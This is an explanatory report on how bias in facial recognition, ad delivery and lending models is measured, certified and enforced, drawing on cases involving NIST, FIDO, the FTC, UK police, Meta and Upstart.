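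In 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The agency also used 1.6 million police photographs from the FBI to test one-to-many search, in which an algorithm looks for one face in a database. NIST (2019) reported more false positives for African American women in these searches, but not from every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

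### Have the gaps narrowed?

Leading algorithms have become more accurate. The French company Idemia reported that its 2026 entry made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). The 2026 entry also came first in searches of police photographs, including one of a database of 12 million people. But these results measure total errors, and an algorithm that halved its errors for every group would leave a tenfold gap between groups unchanged.

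NIST last updated its table of demographic gaps in March 2025, so the table doesn't show how the 2026 entries affected those gaps. Some leading products had small gaps well before then. In 2022 Idemia announced near-identical false match rates across groups and said its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate in NIST's table (Biometric Update, *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*).

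That announcement is a sign that publication created some competition over fairness, because without a public table there would have been no ranking to advertise. It is harder to know whether publication narrowed the gaps. The fairest algorithms tend to be accurate ones, so a developer that cared only about accuracy might have narrowed its gap without trying to. NIST also names every developer in its table, so there is no unnamed group to compare them with. Because the agency calculates several measures of the gap, a vendor can advertise whichever one puts it first.

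The Security Industry Association, the vendors' trade association, argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that large relative gaps can be unimportant when both error rates are small. It gives an example from NIST in which the false match rate was 0.1% for black women, ten times the rate for white men. If 10,000 strangers each tried to unlock one person's phone, about ten would succeed at the higher rate and one at the lower.

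In a search of a large database, small rates add up. If an algorithm compares a face with *N* photographs of other people, and each comparison has a false match rate *r*, the chance of at least one false match is:

$$1-(1-r)^N$$

Suppose *r* is one in a million for white men and ten in a million for black women, and the database holds 100,000 photographs from the same group as the person in the search. The chance of a false match is then about 10% for a white man and 63% for a black woman. A tenfold gap can therefore matter a great deal in a police database even if it hardly matters on a phone. NIST warns that this formula does not fit every search algorithm, because some do more than compare the face with each photograph in turn, and those need separate tests.

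### A working certificate for selfie checks

NIST publishes results but does not issue certificates. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes standards for signing in without passwords, does. Its face verification certificate, which it launched in 2024, covers software that compares a customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document, as a bank might do when someone opens an account online. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024) sets out an optional test for bias:

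1. The vendor chooses the matching threshold, which must then stay fixed, and gives the product to a laboratory that FIDO has accredited. The laboratory may not pass the volunteers' images back to the vendor.
2. The laboratory recruits at least 245 people, compared with 25 or 100 for the ordinary certificate. They report their own age, gender and skin tone.
3. The volunteers try to verify their identity, and the laboratory counts how often the software wrongly rejects them.
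4. The product passes if the false rejection rate is below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups.

FIDO's scheme is much closer to a real bias certificate than schemes that score a vendor's documents, because an independent laboratory tests the product on real people and compares the result with a published pass mark. FIDO also trains and audits the laboratories.

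However, a vendor can obtain the ordinary certificate without taking the bias test, so a buyer has to ask which certificate the vendor holds. The FIDO Alliance's launch announcement made this easy to miss, since it described the programme as assessing performance across skin tone, age and gender without mentioning that this part was optional.

The pass mark limits each group's error rate but not the difference between groups. A product that wrongly rejected 0.5% of light-skinned customers and 5.5% of dark-skinned ones would pass, despite an elevenfold gap. The test also doesn't combine skin tone with gender, so it could miss poor performance on darker-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates in Gender Shades. If the volunteers were spread evenly, only about 41 would be women in the darkest of the three skin-tone groups.

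The bias test doesn't count false acceptances, although NIST found that false match rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to 100. A bank's customers could therefore face unequal risks from identity thieves, and the certificate would not show it. Including false acceptances would be hard in practice because fifty people make only 1,225 different pairs, too few to measure an error that should happen less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

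FIDO Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics* explains that the figure of 6% came from simulations. With groups of about 50 people, it keeps the chance of finding a difference that does not exist below 5%. This protects fair products but lets some unfair ones through. If 50 dark-skinned customers each try a product once, and it really rejects 8% of such customers, it has about a 23% chance of rejecting no more than two of them and passing. Repeated attempts by the same people would help only somewhat, because a face that the software rejects once is likely to be rejected again.

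In Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*, FIDO's director of certification, Paul Heim, described the requirements as a balancing act and a "start line". They had to be feasible for vendors. One of the specification's editors works for iProov, whose product was the first to earn the certificate. An accredited laboratory still had to test that product, but vendors' role in writing the requirements is relevant to buyers. Buyers also can't tell from the list of certified products whether any vendor reduced bias to get onto it.

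### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

A vendor can skip the test and still claim that its software has no bias. IntelliVision, a Californian company whose software recognises faces for home security systems, advertised that its product worked with "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and altered copies of those pictures, rather than on the millions of faces it advertised.

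Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's results undermined IntelliVision's claims about accuracy and bias. The company had submitted its algorithms to a public test, so an investigator could compare its advertising with figures that the company did not control.

All five commissioners voted for the settlement, and the FTC made it final in January 2025. IntelliVision may not misrepresent how well its software performs for different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, and it must have competent and reliable testing before it claims the software is unbiased. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), and each violation can cost up to $51,744.

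These terms restrict what IntelliVision says about its software but don't require it to make the software less biased, so the company could comply by removing a claim from its website. The case still helps honest certifiers, because a certificate is worth little if a developer's competitors can make the same claim without being tested.

### Britain's police database

British police have had detailed test results since 2024 and responded very differently from Microsoft. Each month, forces across the UK run around 25,000 searches comparing faces from security cameras, phones and social media with the Police National Database's 19 million or so custody photographs. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the database's algorithm, supplied by the German company Cognitec.

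If the right person was in the database, the algorithm returned that person in over 99% of searches, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The bias appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. Quinn reports that the algorithm wrongly produced a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people, which would be 4, 400 and 550 false leads in 10,000 searches for each group. The Home Office described this as a problem "in a limited set of circumstances".

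Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when these results came out in December 2025. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, based on internal documents, that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and that their national council ordered a higher matching threshold. The change greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

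The forces did lose some correct matches, as happens with any higher threshold. But they were counting all leads, true and false alike. Without knowing how many of the missing matches were correct, nobody could say whether the forces had lost many suspects or mostly false matches.

For over a year, the police faced no outside pressure to keep the fairer setting, because the bias was kept secret. The data-protection regulator learned of the bias only in the week before its statement of 5 December 2025, and called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). Gender Shades, by comparison, gave companies seven weeks before publication.

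The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that NPL found settings at which the new algorithm searched accurately with no significant difference between groups. That result therefore depends on the police choosing and keeping those settings, which they had failed to do with the old algorithm. The replacement has also been slow to arrive. The government planned to try it out in early 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published that November, says that forces can have it "from next year".

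Until then, the main protection is the rule that trained staff check every possible match and look for other evidence. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some acted on one without enough further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025, but they could not show how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

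The government now plans a law requiring independent bias tests of police technology, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using it. The announcement sets no limit on the gap between groups. The watchdog would need such a limit and would have to monitor the threshold as well as the algorithm.

### From the laboratory to the street

Essex Police had test results and an accreditation to cite when it put live facial recognition cameras on its vans. The cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists July 2022 results from NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security, both provided by the supplier, Corsight. It also lists accreditation under ISO 42001, a management standard that sets no limit on bias.

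The force also commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge, who recruited nearly 200 people for a test during a real deployment. The cameras recognised about half of those on the watchlist, and false alerts were extremely rare, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. But the system recognised men more often than women, and black participants significantly more often than others. The force paused its use of the cameras, but by March 2026 it was preparing to use them again, believing that a software update had solved the problem. The Daily Perspective's *Algorithm Bias Halts Essex Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) reports that a second assessment did not find the same bias.

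The system was biased in that it correctly identified black people more often than others, so a certifier that checked only for false matches would have approved it. Correct recognition benefits a customer opening a bank account, but it can mean arrest for someone on a watchlist. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Computer Weekly that black offenders who walked past the cameras were more likely to be identified than other offenders.

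Laboratory photographs can also be much better than those the police use. The inspectors found that officers had searched the national database with blurred pictures and pictures showing more than one person. Some searches also included people whose custody photographs the police should have deleted.

A false match can cause serious harm if staff do not check it carefully. Police detained Porcha Woodruff, an American woman who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer could have prevented her arrest by watching the video carefully, though a more accurate algorithm might also have prevented the match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, up to March 2026.

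Bias can also arise from whom the police choose to scan. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, and they also had NPL test it in police use, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). In 2025, officers in South Wales used phones to scan 271 people they had picked out. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of them, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there (Bot Mutiny, *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%*, 2026). The force is reviewing its approach. A perfect algorithm would not have changed these percentages, because officers chose whom to scan before using the software.

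## Testing and priorities inside companies

Britain's police chiefs gave up a fairer setting on their search software because forces wanted more leads. Companies face similar choices, since fixing a product usually takes time or money, or removes some of what customers like about it.

Suppose an analyst at the hiring tool's vendor tests the tool and gets the impact ratio of 0.6. The analyst can't repair it alone. An engineer needs a few weeks to find the cause, so a product manager has to postpone other work. If the training data are at fault, someone with a budget has to pay for better data. If the repaired tool is slightly less accurate, an executive has to decide to sell it anyway. Any of these people can stop the repair by doing nothing, and outsiders will seldom hear about it.

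Two legal agreements, one with Meta and one with the lender Upstart, made some of these decisions public. An experiment with about 400 programmers examined the role of engineers.

### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over how it delivers housing advertisements. Advertisers choose an audience, but Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the advertisement, and the government alleged that the software discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The two sides settled within a week. The penalty was $115,054, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, which was the most the law then allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. The settlement also required Meta to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

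The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible share starts from everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days, and it is the group's share of all the advertising views in that audience. The delivery share is the group's share of the views of this particular advertisement. The "variance" is half the sum of the gaps:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible share}_g-\text{delivery share}_g\right|$$

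If men and women each make up 50% of eligible users, but women get 60% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

To reduce the variance, the system intervenes in the auction that Meta runs each time it has a space to fill. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{quality score}$$

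The action rate is the chance that a given user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an advertiser bids 5 for a housing advertisement with a quality score of 0.02, and Meta's software predicts that 2% of men and 3% of women will click. The advertisement's total value is 0.12 for a man and 0.17 for a woman. If a rival advertisement has a total value of 0.15 for both, it wins the auctions for men, so only women see the housing advertisement, even though the advertiser wanted to reach both.

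The system can correct this in two ways. Multiplying the bid by 1.4 for men raises the total to 0.16, and men see the advertisement too. Multiplying it by 0.8 for women lowers the total to 0.14, and then nobody sees it. Both remove the disparity between these two users. (The real system does not receive any individual's race or sex. It works from a summary of each user and from measurements of the whole audience.)

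### The targets and the outside reviewer

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets for the share of Meta's housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance, and said that the court would oversee the company's compliance until 27 June 2026. The consultancy Guidehouse reviewed the results every four months. According to its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta met all the targets between May and August 2024. The report's table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 views.

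| Variance | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% of advertisements | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, though the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the steps of the calculation on artificial data. These checks would catch a mistake in the method or the arithmetic, but a reviewer who receives only totals can't easily tell whether Meta counted the views correctly.

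### Testing the system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as paying customers. Meta applies it to any advertisement that the advertiser labels as housing, so the researchers ran each advertisement with and without that label. They couldn't use real housing advertisements, which must carry the label, so they chose six others. One was for a hair product that they expected Meta to show mainly to black women, and another was for golf.

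Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of black and white men and women, and arranged them so that a viewer's location indicated their race. They tested every advertisement for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs and cost about $1,440 in advertising.

The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the label. With the label, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Differences by sex were small in most tests even without the label. By this measure, the system did what the settlement required. But outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average delivery of the labelled advertisements. If the system steered every advertisement towards the same wrong mix, the measured variance would still be low.

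The labelled advertisements also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. The second figure largely follows from the first, because a fixed budget that reaches fewer people costs more per person. In four of the six tests for the hair product, the labelled advertisement reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Researchers call this levelling down, and it corresponds to the 0.8 in the auction example.

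### Did users benefit?

The people who wrote the settlement presumably wanted more people from neglected groups to see homes they could rent or buy. But the target counts views instead of viewers, so Meta could comply by showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, as Imana and colleagues point out.

It also gives every advertisement the same weight. Meta is allowed to miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of advertisements. Using a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that if the exempted 19% were the largest ones, they would account for 79% of all views. They do not show that Meta has used the exemption this way. Guidehouse's figures are slightly reassuring, since advertisements with more than 1,000 views did a little better than the wider set that starts at 300. But an advertisement with a million views would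 be in the same category as one with 1,100.

The loss of reach matters less for some advertisements than for others. A flat goes to only one tenant, so if fewer people see the advertisement but a fairer share of them are black, a black applicant's chance of getting the flat may still improve, even though fewer black people knew about it. But when a college has empty places, anyone who doesn't see its advertisement may be a student who never applies. Levelling down is therefore a weaker objection for housing than it first seems, while the objection about views and viewers applies to every kind of advertisement.

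The extra cost was probably avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for black men, black women, white men and white women. In most tests, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Few advertisers know their audience's race, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. To do that, it would have to sort individual users by estimated race, which its present design avoids.

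At its launch, Meta (2023) described the system as a tangible improvement that would bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. Meta acknowledged that the system pursues several goals and is unlikely to achieve each perfectly, that it can learn little from advertisements with few views, and that the choice of baseline remains open to discussion. It did not list higher costs for advertisers among these difficulties. The system achieved Meta's stated aim, which never included increasing the number of people who see housing advertisements.

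### The same system without legal targets

Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement under those labels too. With no label, 60–65% of the people who saw it were black. With the housing label, the figure was 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%. With the job and credit labels, it was 55–60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% that the settlement allows for housing.

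This comparison holds the company, the system and the advertisement constant. The most obvious difference is that a court could enforce the targets for housing, while Meta has published no targets for jobs or credit. The evidence covers only one product and three audiences, so the gap might be smaller for other advertisements. But it suggests that Meta's engineers knew how to reduce the disparity further and that the company chose not to where nobody required it.

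Meta's developer page *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still requires US advertisers to label financial ads. The label alone doesn't show how strictly the system treats those ads. If court oversight ended in June 2026 as planned, Meta no longer has to prove that it meets the housing targets either, although the Fair Housing Act still applies.

### A monitor at Upstart

Upstart, by contrast, let outsiders examine its model but kept the final decision for itself. Its online platform uses machine learning to approve and price loans, based partly on where applicants studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that this could penalise graduates of colleges that mainly serve black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the analysis, but in December it signed an agreement with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil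 rights organisation, that appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to test the model.

The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, already required Upstart to check its model for adverse impact and to research less discriminatory versions. The agreement added an outside tester and public reports.

Before the monitor's tests began, Upstart switched on its own initiative from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. To avoid penalising colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group, it adjusted the figures so that these colleges had the same average as the rest.

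Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, summarises the tests. The monitor first checked whether any input predicted repayment only because it stood in for race, sex, national origin or age, and found no good evidence of this. The method examined inputs one at a time, so it could have missed combinations that the model forms internally. The monitor then compared outcomes and found that differences in interest rates were too small to trigger further work, but black applicants' approval rates were low enough to do so. The trigger was an impact ratio below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule.

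The approval gap did not show that Upstart had broken the law, because Relman Colfax had compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness, as it explained in an earlier report. But because of the gap, the monitor had to search for a less discriminatory alternative by trying different settings and combinations of inputs. It found a version that would have reduced the disparity for black applicants.

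### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) describes a dispute over an alternative model that the monitor had proposed. According to Relman Colfax, whose account differs slightly, Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor did not recommend adopting the alternative. It recommended a rule for choosing among future models, and Upstart rejected the part about accuracy.

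Suppose Upstart's current model scores 80 for accuracy, and normal uncertainty means that its true performance could lie anywhere from 78 to 82. An alternative approves more black applicants and scores 79. The monitor would accept it, because 79 is within the range in which the current model might perform anyway. Upstart would compare the two models directly. If the alternative came out one point worse on the same borrowers again and again, the loss would be real, and Upstart would reject the alternative. (The scores are invented, but the two rules are those in the report.)

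Upstart's direct comparison is the better way to find out whether a difference exists. One runner may beat another in every race even if their times vary from day to day by more than the gap between them. But the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter, which a direct comparison can't answer. Some lenders that Relman Colfax had observed accept a set drop in accuracy, such as 5%, because they tolerate the same drop as a model ages. Upstart replied that its business depends on accurate predictions because the lenders and investors who supply the money are sensitive to accuracy.

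The tests didn't settle the matter. An alternative could predict defaults about as well as the current model, but Upstart also predicts early repayment, which affects what investors earn. Relman Colfax, the monitor, expected a fairer model to benefit Upstart directly and to affect its lenders and investors, who might then supply less money. It also conceded that a court could side with Upstart.

Relman Colfax warned that a company that accepts only equally accurate alternative models will rarely if ever adopt one, because engineers built the current model to be as accurate as possible. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not validate it. Because of operating costs, Upstart planned to use its newest search method mainly when the impact ratio falls below 0.80.

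Upstart still adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger and better tests before every update. Most of these are changes to procedure, and the final report gives no figure showing whether the approval gap shrank. The company called the gap an industry-wide challenge rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a different model could have removed.

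A monitor with the power to order changes could have made Upstart adopt the next suitable alternative. But Upstart might have refused to sign an agreement that gave the monitor this power, and the public would then know much less about how a lender tests its model. As a compromise, an arbitrator could decide disputes over accuracy, as the court could decide disputes over the information Meta had to provide.

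### An experiment with programmers

Executives decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but engineers have to build the fairer model. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested what helps them do so. About 400 people, most from a university machine learning course and 60 of them freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of details found in a job application. They then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also changed the sex listed in otherwise identical profiles to see whether the predictions changed.

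They assigned the programmers at random to four conditions:

1. Training data with realistic gaps in who was included. An employer's records have gaps of this kind if they contain results only for the people it hired.
2. Training data without those gaps.
3. The flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for the gaps.

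Within each condition, they also varied how much the programmers could gain by doing well.

Better data reduced bias most. About a third of the benefit came from programmers with good data working longer and responding more to incentives, presumably because an extra hour achieved more. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered, and had little effect on bias. Programmers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of programmers who had received only the reminder. The published summary gives no separate figure for the effect of incentives on bias.

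Programs written by women, members of minorities and people who showed little implicit bias in a psychological test were not detectably less biased than other people's. However, men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. Hiring better-intentioned engineers will probably not fix a company's biased product.

The experiment is the only evidence here that compares randomly assigned groups, but it covered homework and short contracts rather than products with customers. The result for the technical guide also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers could randomly assign who received the guide but not who understood it. Stronger programmers may have both understood it and written less biased programs.

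An audit that reports only a ratio of 0.6 does little more than remind engineers of the problem. The most effective remedy was better data, and engineers usually can't authorise the spending for that.

### What practitioners say and what companies do

For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, build or govern AI systems. They said that they had to justify work on fairness to organisations that cared more about deadlines, budgets and performance figures, and that good intentions faded as a project went on. Company rules on ethics were often vague and unevenly enforced. Several participants wanted common outside standards, such as those in the EU's AI Act, and many saw regulation as a safeguard. Malone-Gawu cites similar complaints from an earlier study by Pant and colleagues, whose participants were unsure how to apply general principles to urgent projects.

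Nine participants are too few to show how common these pressures are, and people who volunteer for an interview about bias may care about it more than their colleagues. They also have reason to blame deadlines and managers for problems in their own work. Malone-Gawu compared the interviews with published documents, but not with the systems the participants had built. If all nine had worked under a strict law, some might have complained about the law instead.

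Companies' behaviour, though, is consistent with what the practitioners said about the value of outside rules. Meta reduced disparities much further for housing, where it had legal targets, than for jobs and credit. This doesn't show what its staff wanted, since some may have argued for the stricter setting everywhere and lost.

Customers can give a company reasons to fix bias or to leave it in place. In facial recognition, publicity about errors seems to have pushed several vendors to fix their systems quickly. Upstart had a reason to refuse a fix, because a less accurate model would hurt its lenders and investors, while the prospective borrowers harmed by the existing model were the ones it rejected. Hiring vendors are in much the same position, since employers pay for the tool.

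Personal conviction has the least evidence behind it. It may determine whether anyone runs a test when no rule requires one, but none of these studies measured that. The reminder in Cowgill's experiment was a kind of appeal to conscience, and it did little to reduce bias. Engineers who care about fairness still need data, skill and a manager who gives them enough time.

### Leverage or paperwork?

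People who work on fairness inside companies might welcome formal tests because a number is harder to dismiss than an opinion. Under Upstart's new procedure, for example, staff have to search for a less discriminatory model when the impact ratio falls below 0.90, so nobody has to persuade a manager that the search is worthwhile. Meta's targets were stronger still, because a product manager who wanted to weaken the system for housing advertisements would have had to explain a missed target to a federal court.

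The opposing worry is that testing occupies the same few specialists with paperwork. Guidehouse had issued five reports on Meta by the end of 2024. In the fifth, it examined sampling, privacy noise and missing postcodes in detail, and concluded each time that the problem did not affect Meta's compliance. That work was necessary to verify whether Meta met its targets, but nobody had asked Guidehouse whether more people were seeing the advertisements. Academics with a small advertising budget answered that question.

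No one measured how staff divided their time in these cases, so it is unknown how much repair work the paperwork displaced. The cases do suggest that a test is more likely to be worth the effort when the parties have agreed on what result triggers a search for alternatives and how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Upstart's 0.90 trigger gave its staff leverage to start a search, but without an agreed rule on accuracy, they had little leverage to make the company use what they found. The original agreement called for alternatives that maintained the model's predictiveness, which each side could interpret differently.

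A company could avoid this by deciding before the test how much accuracy it will give up to reduce bias, who can delay a release and how much it can spend on better data. Executives may resist, because the decision commits them before they know what reducing the bias will require. But a fair limit is easier to agree on before anyone knows whether the less biased model will meet it.
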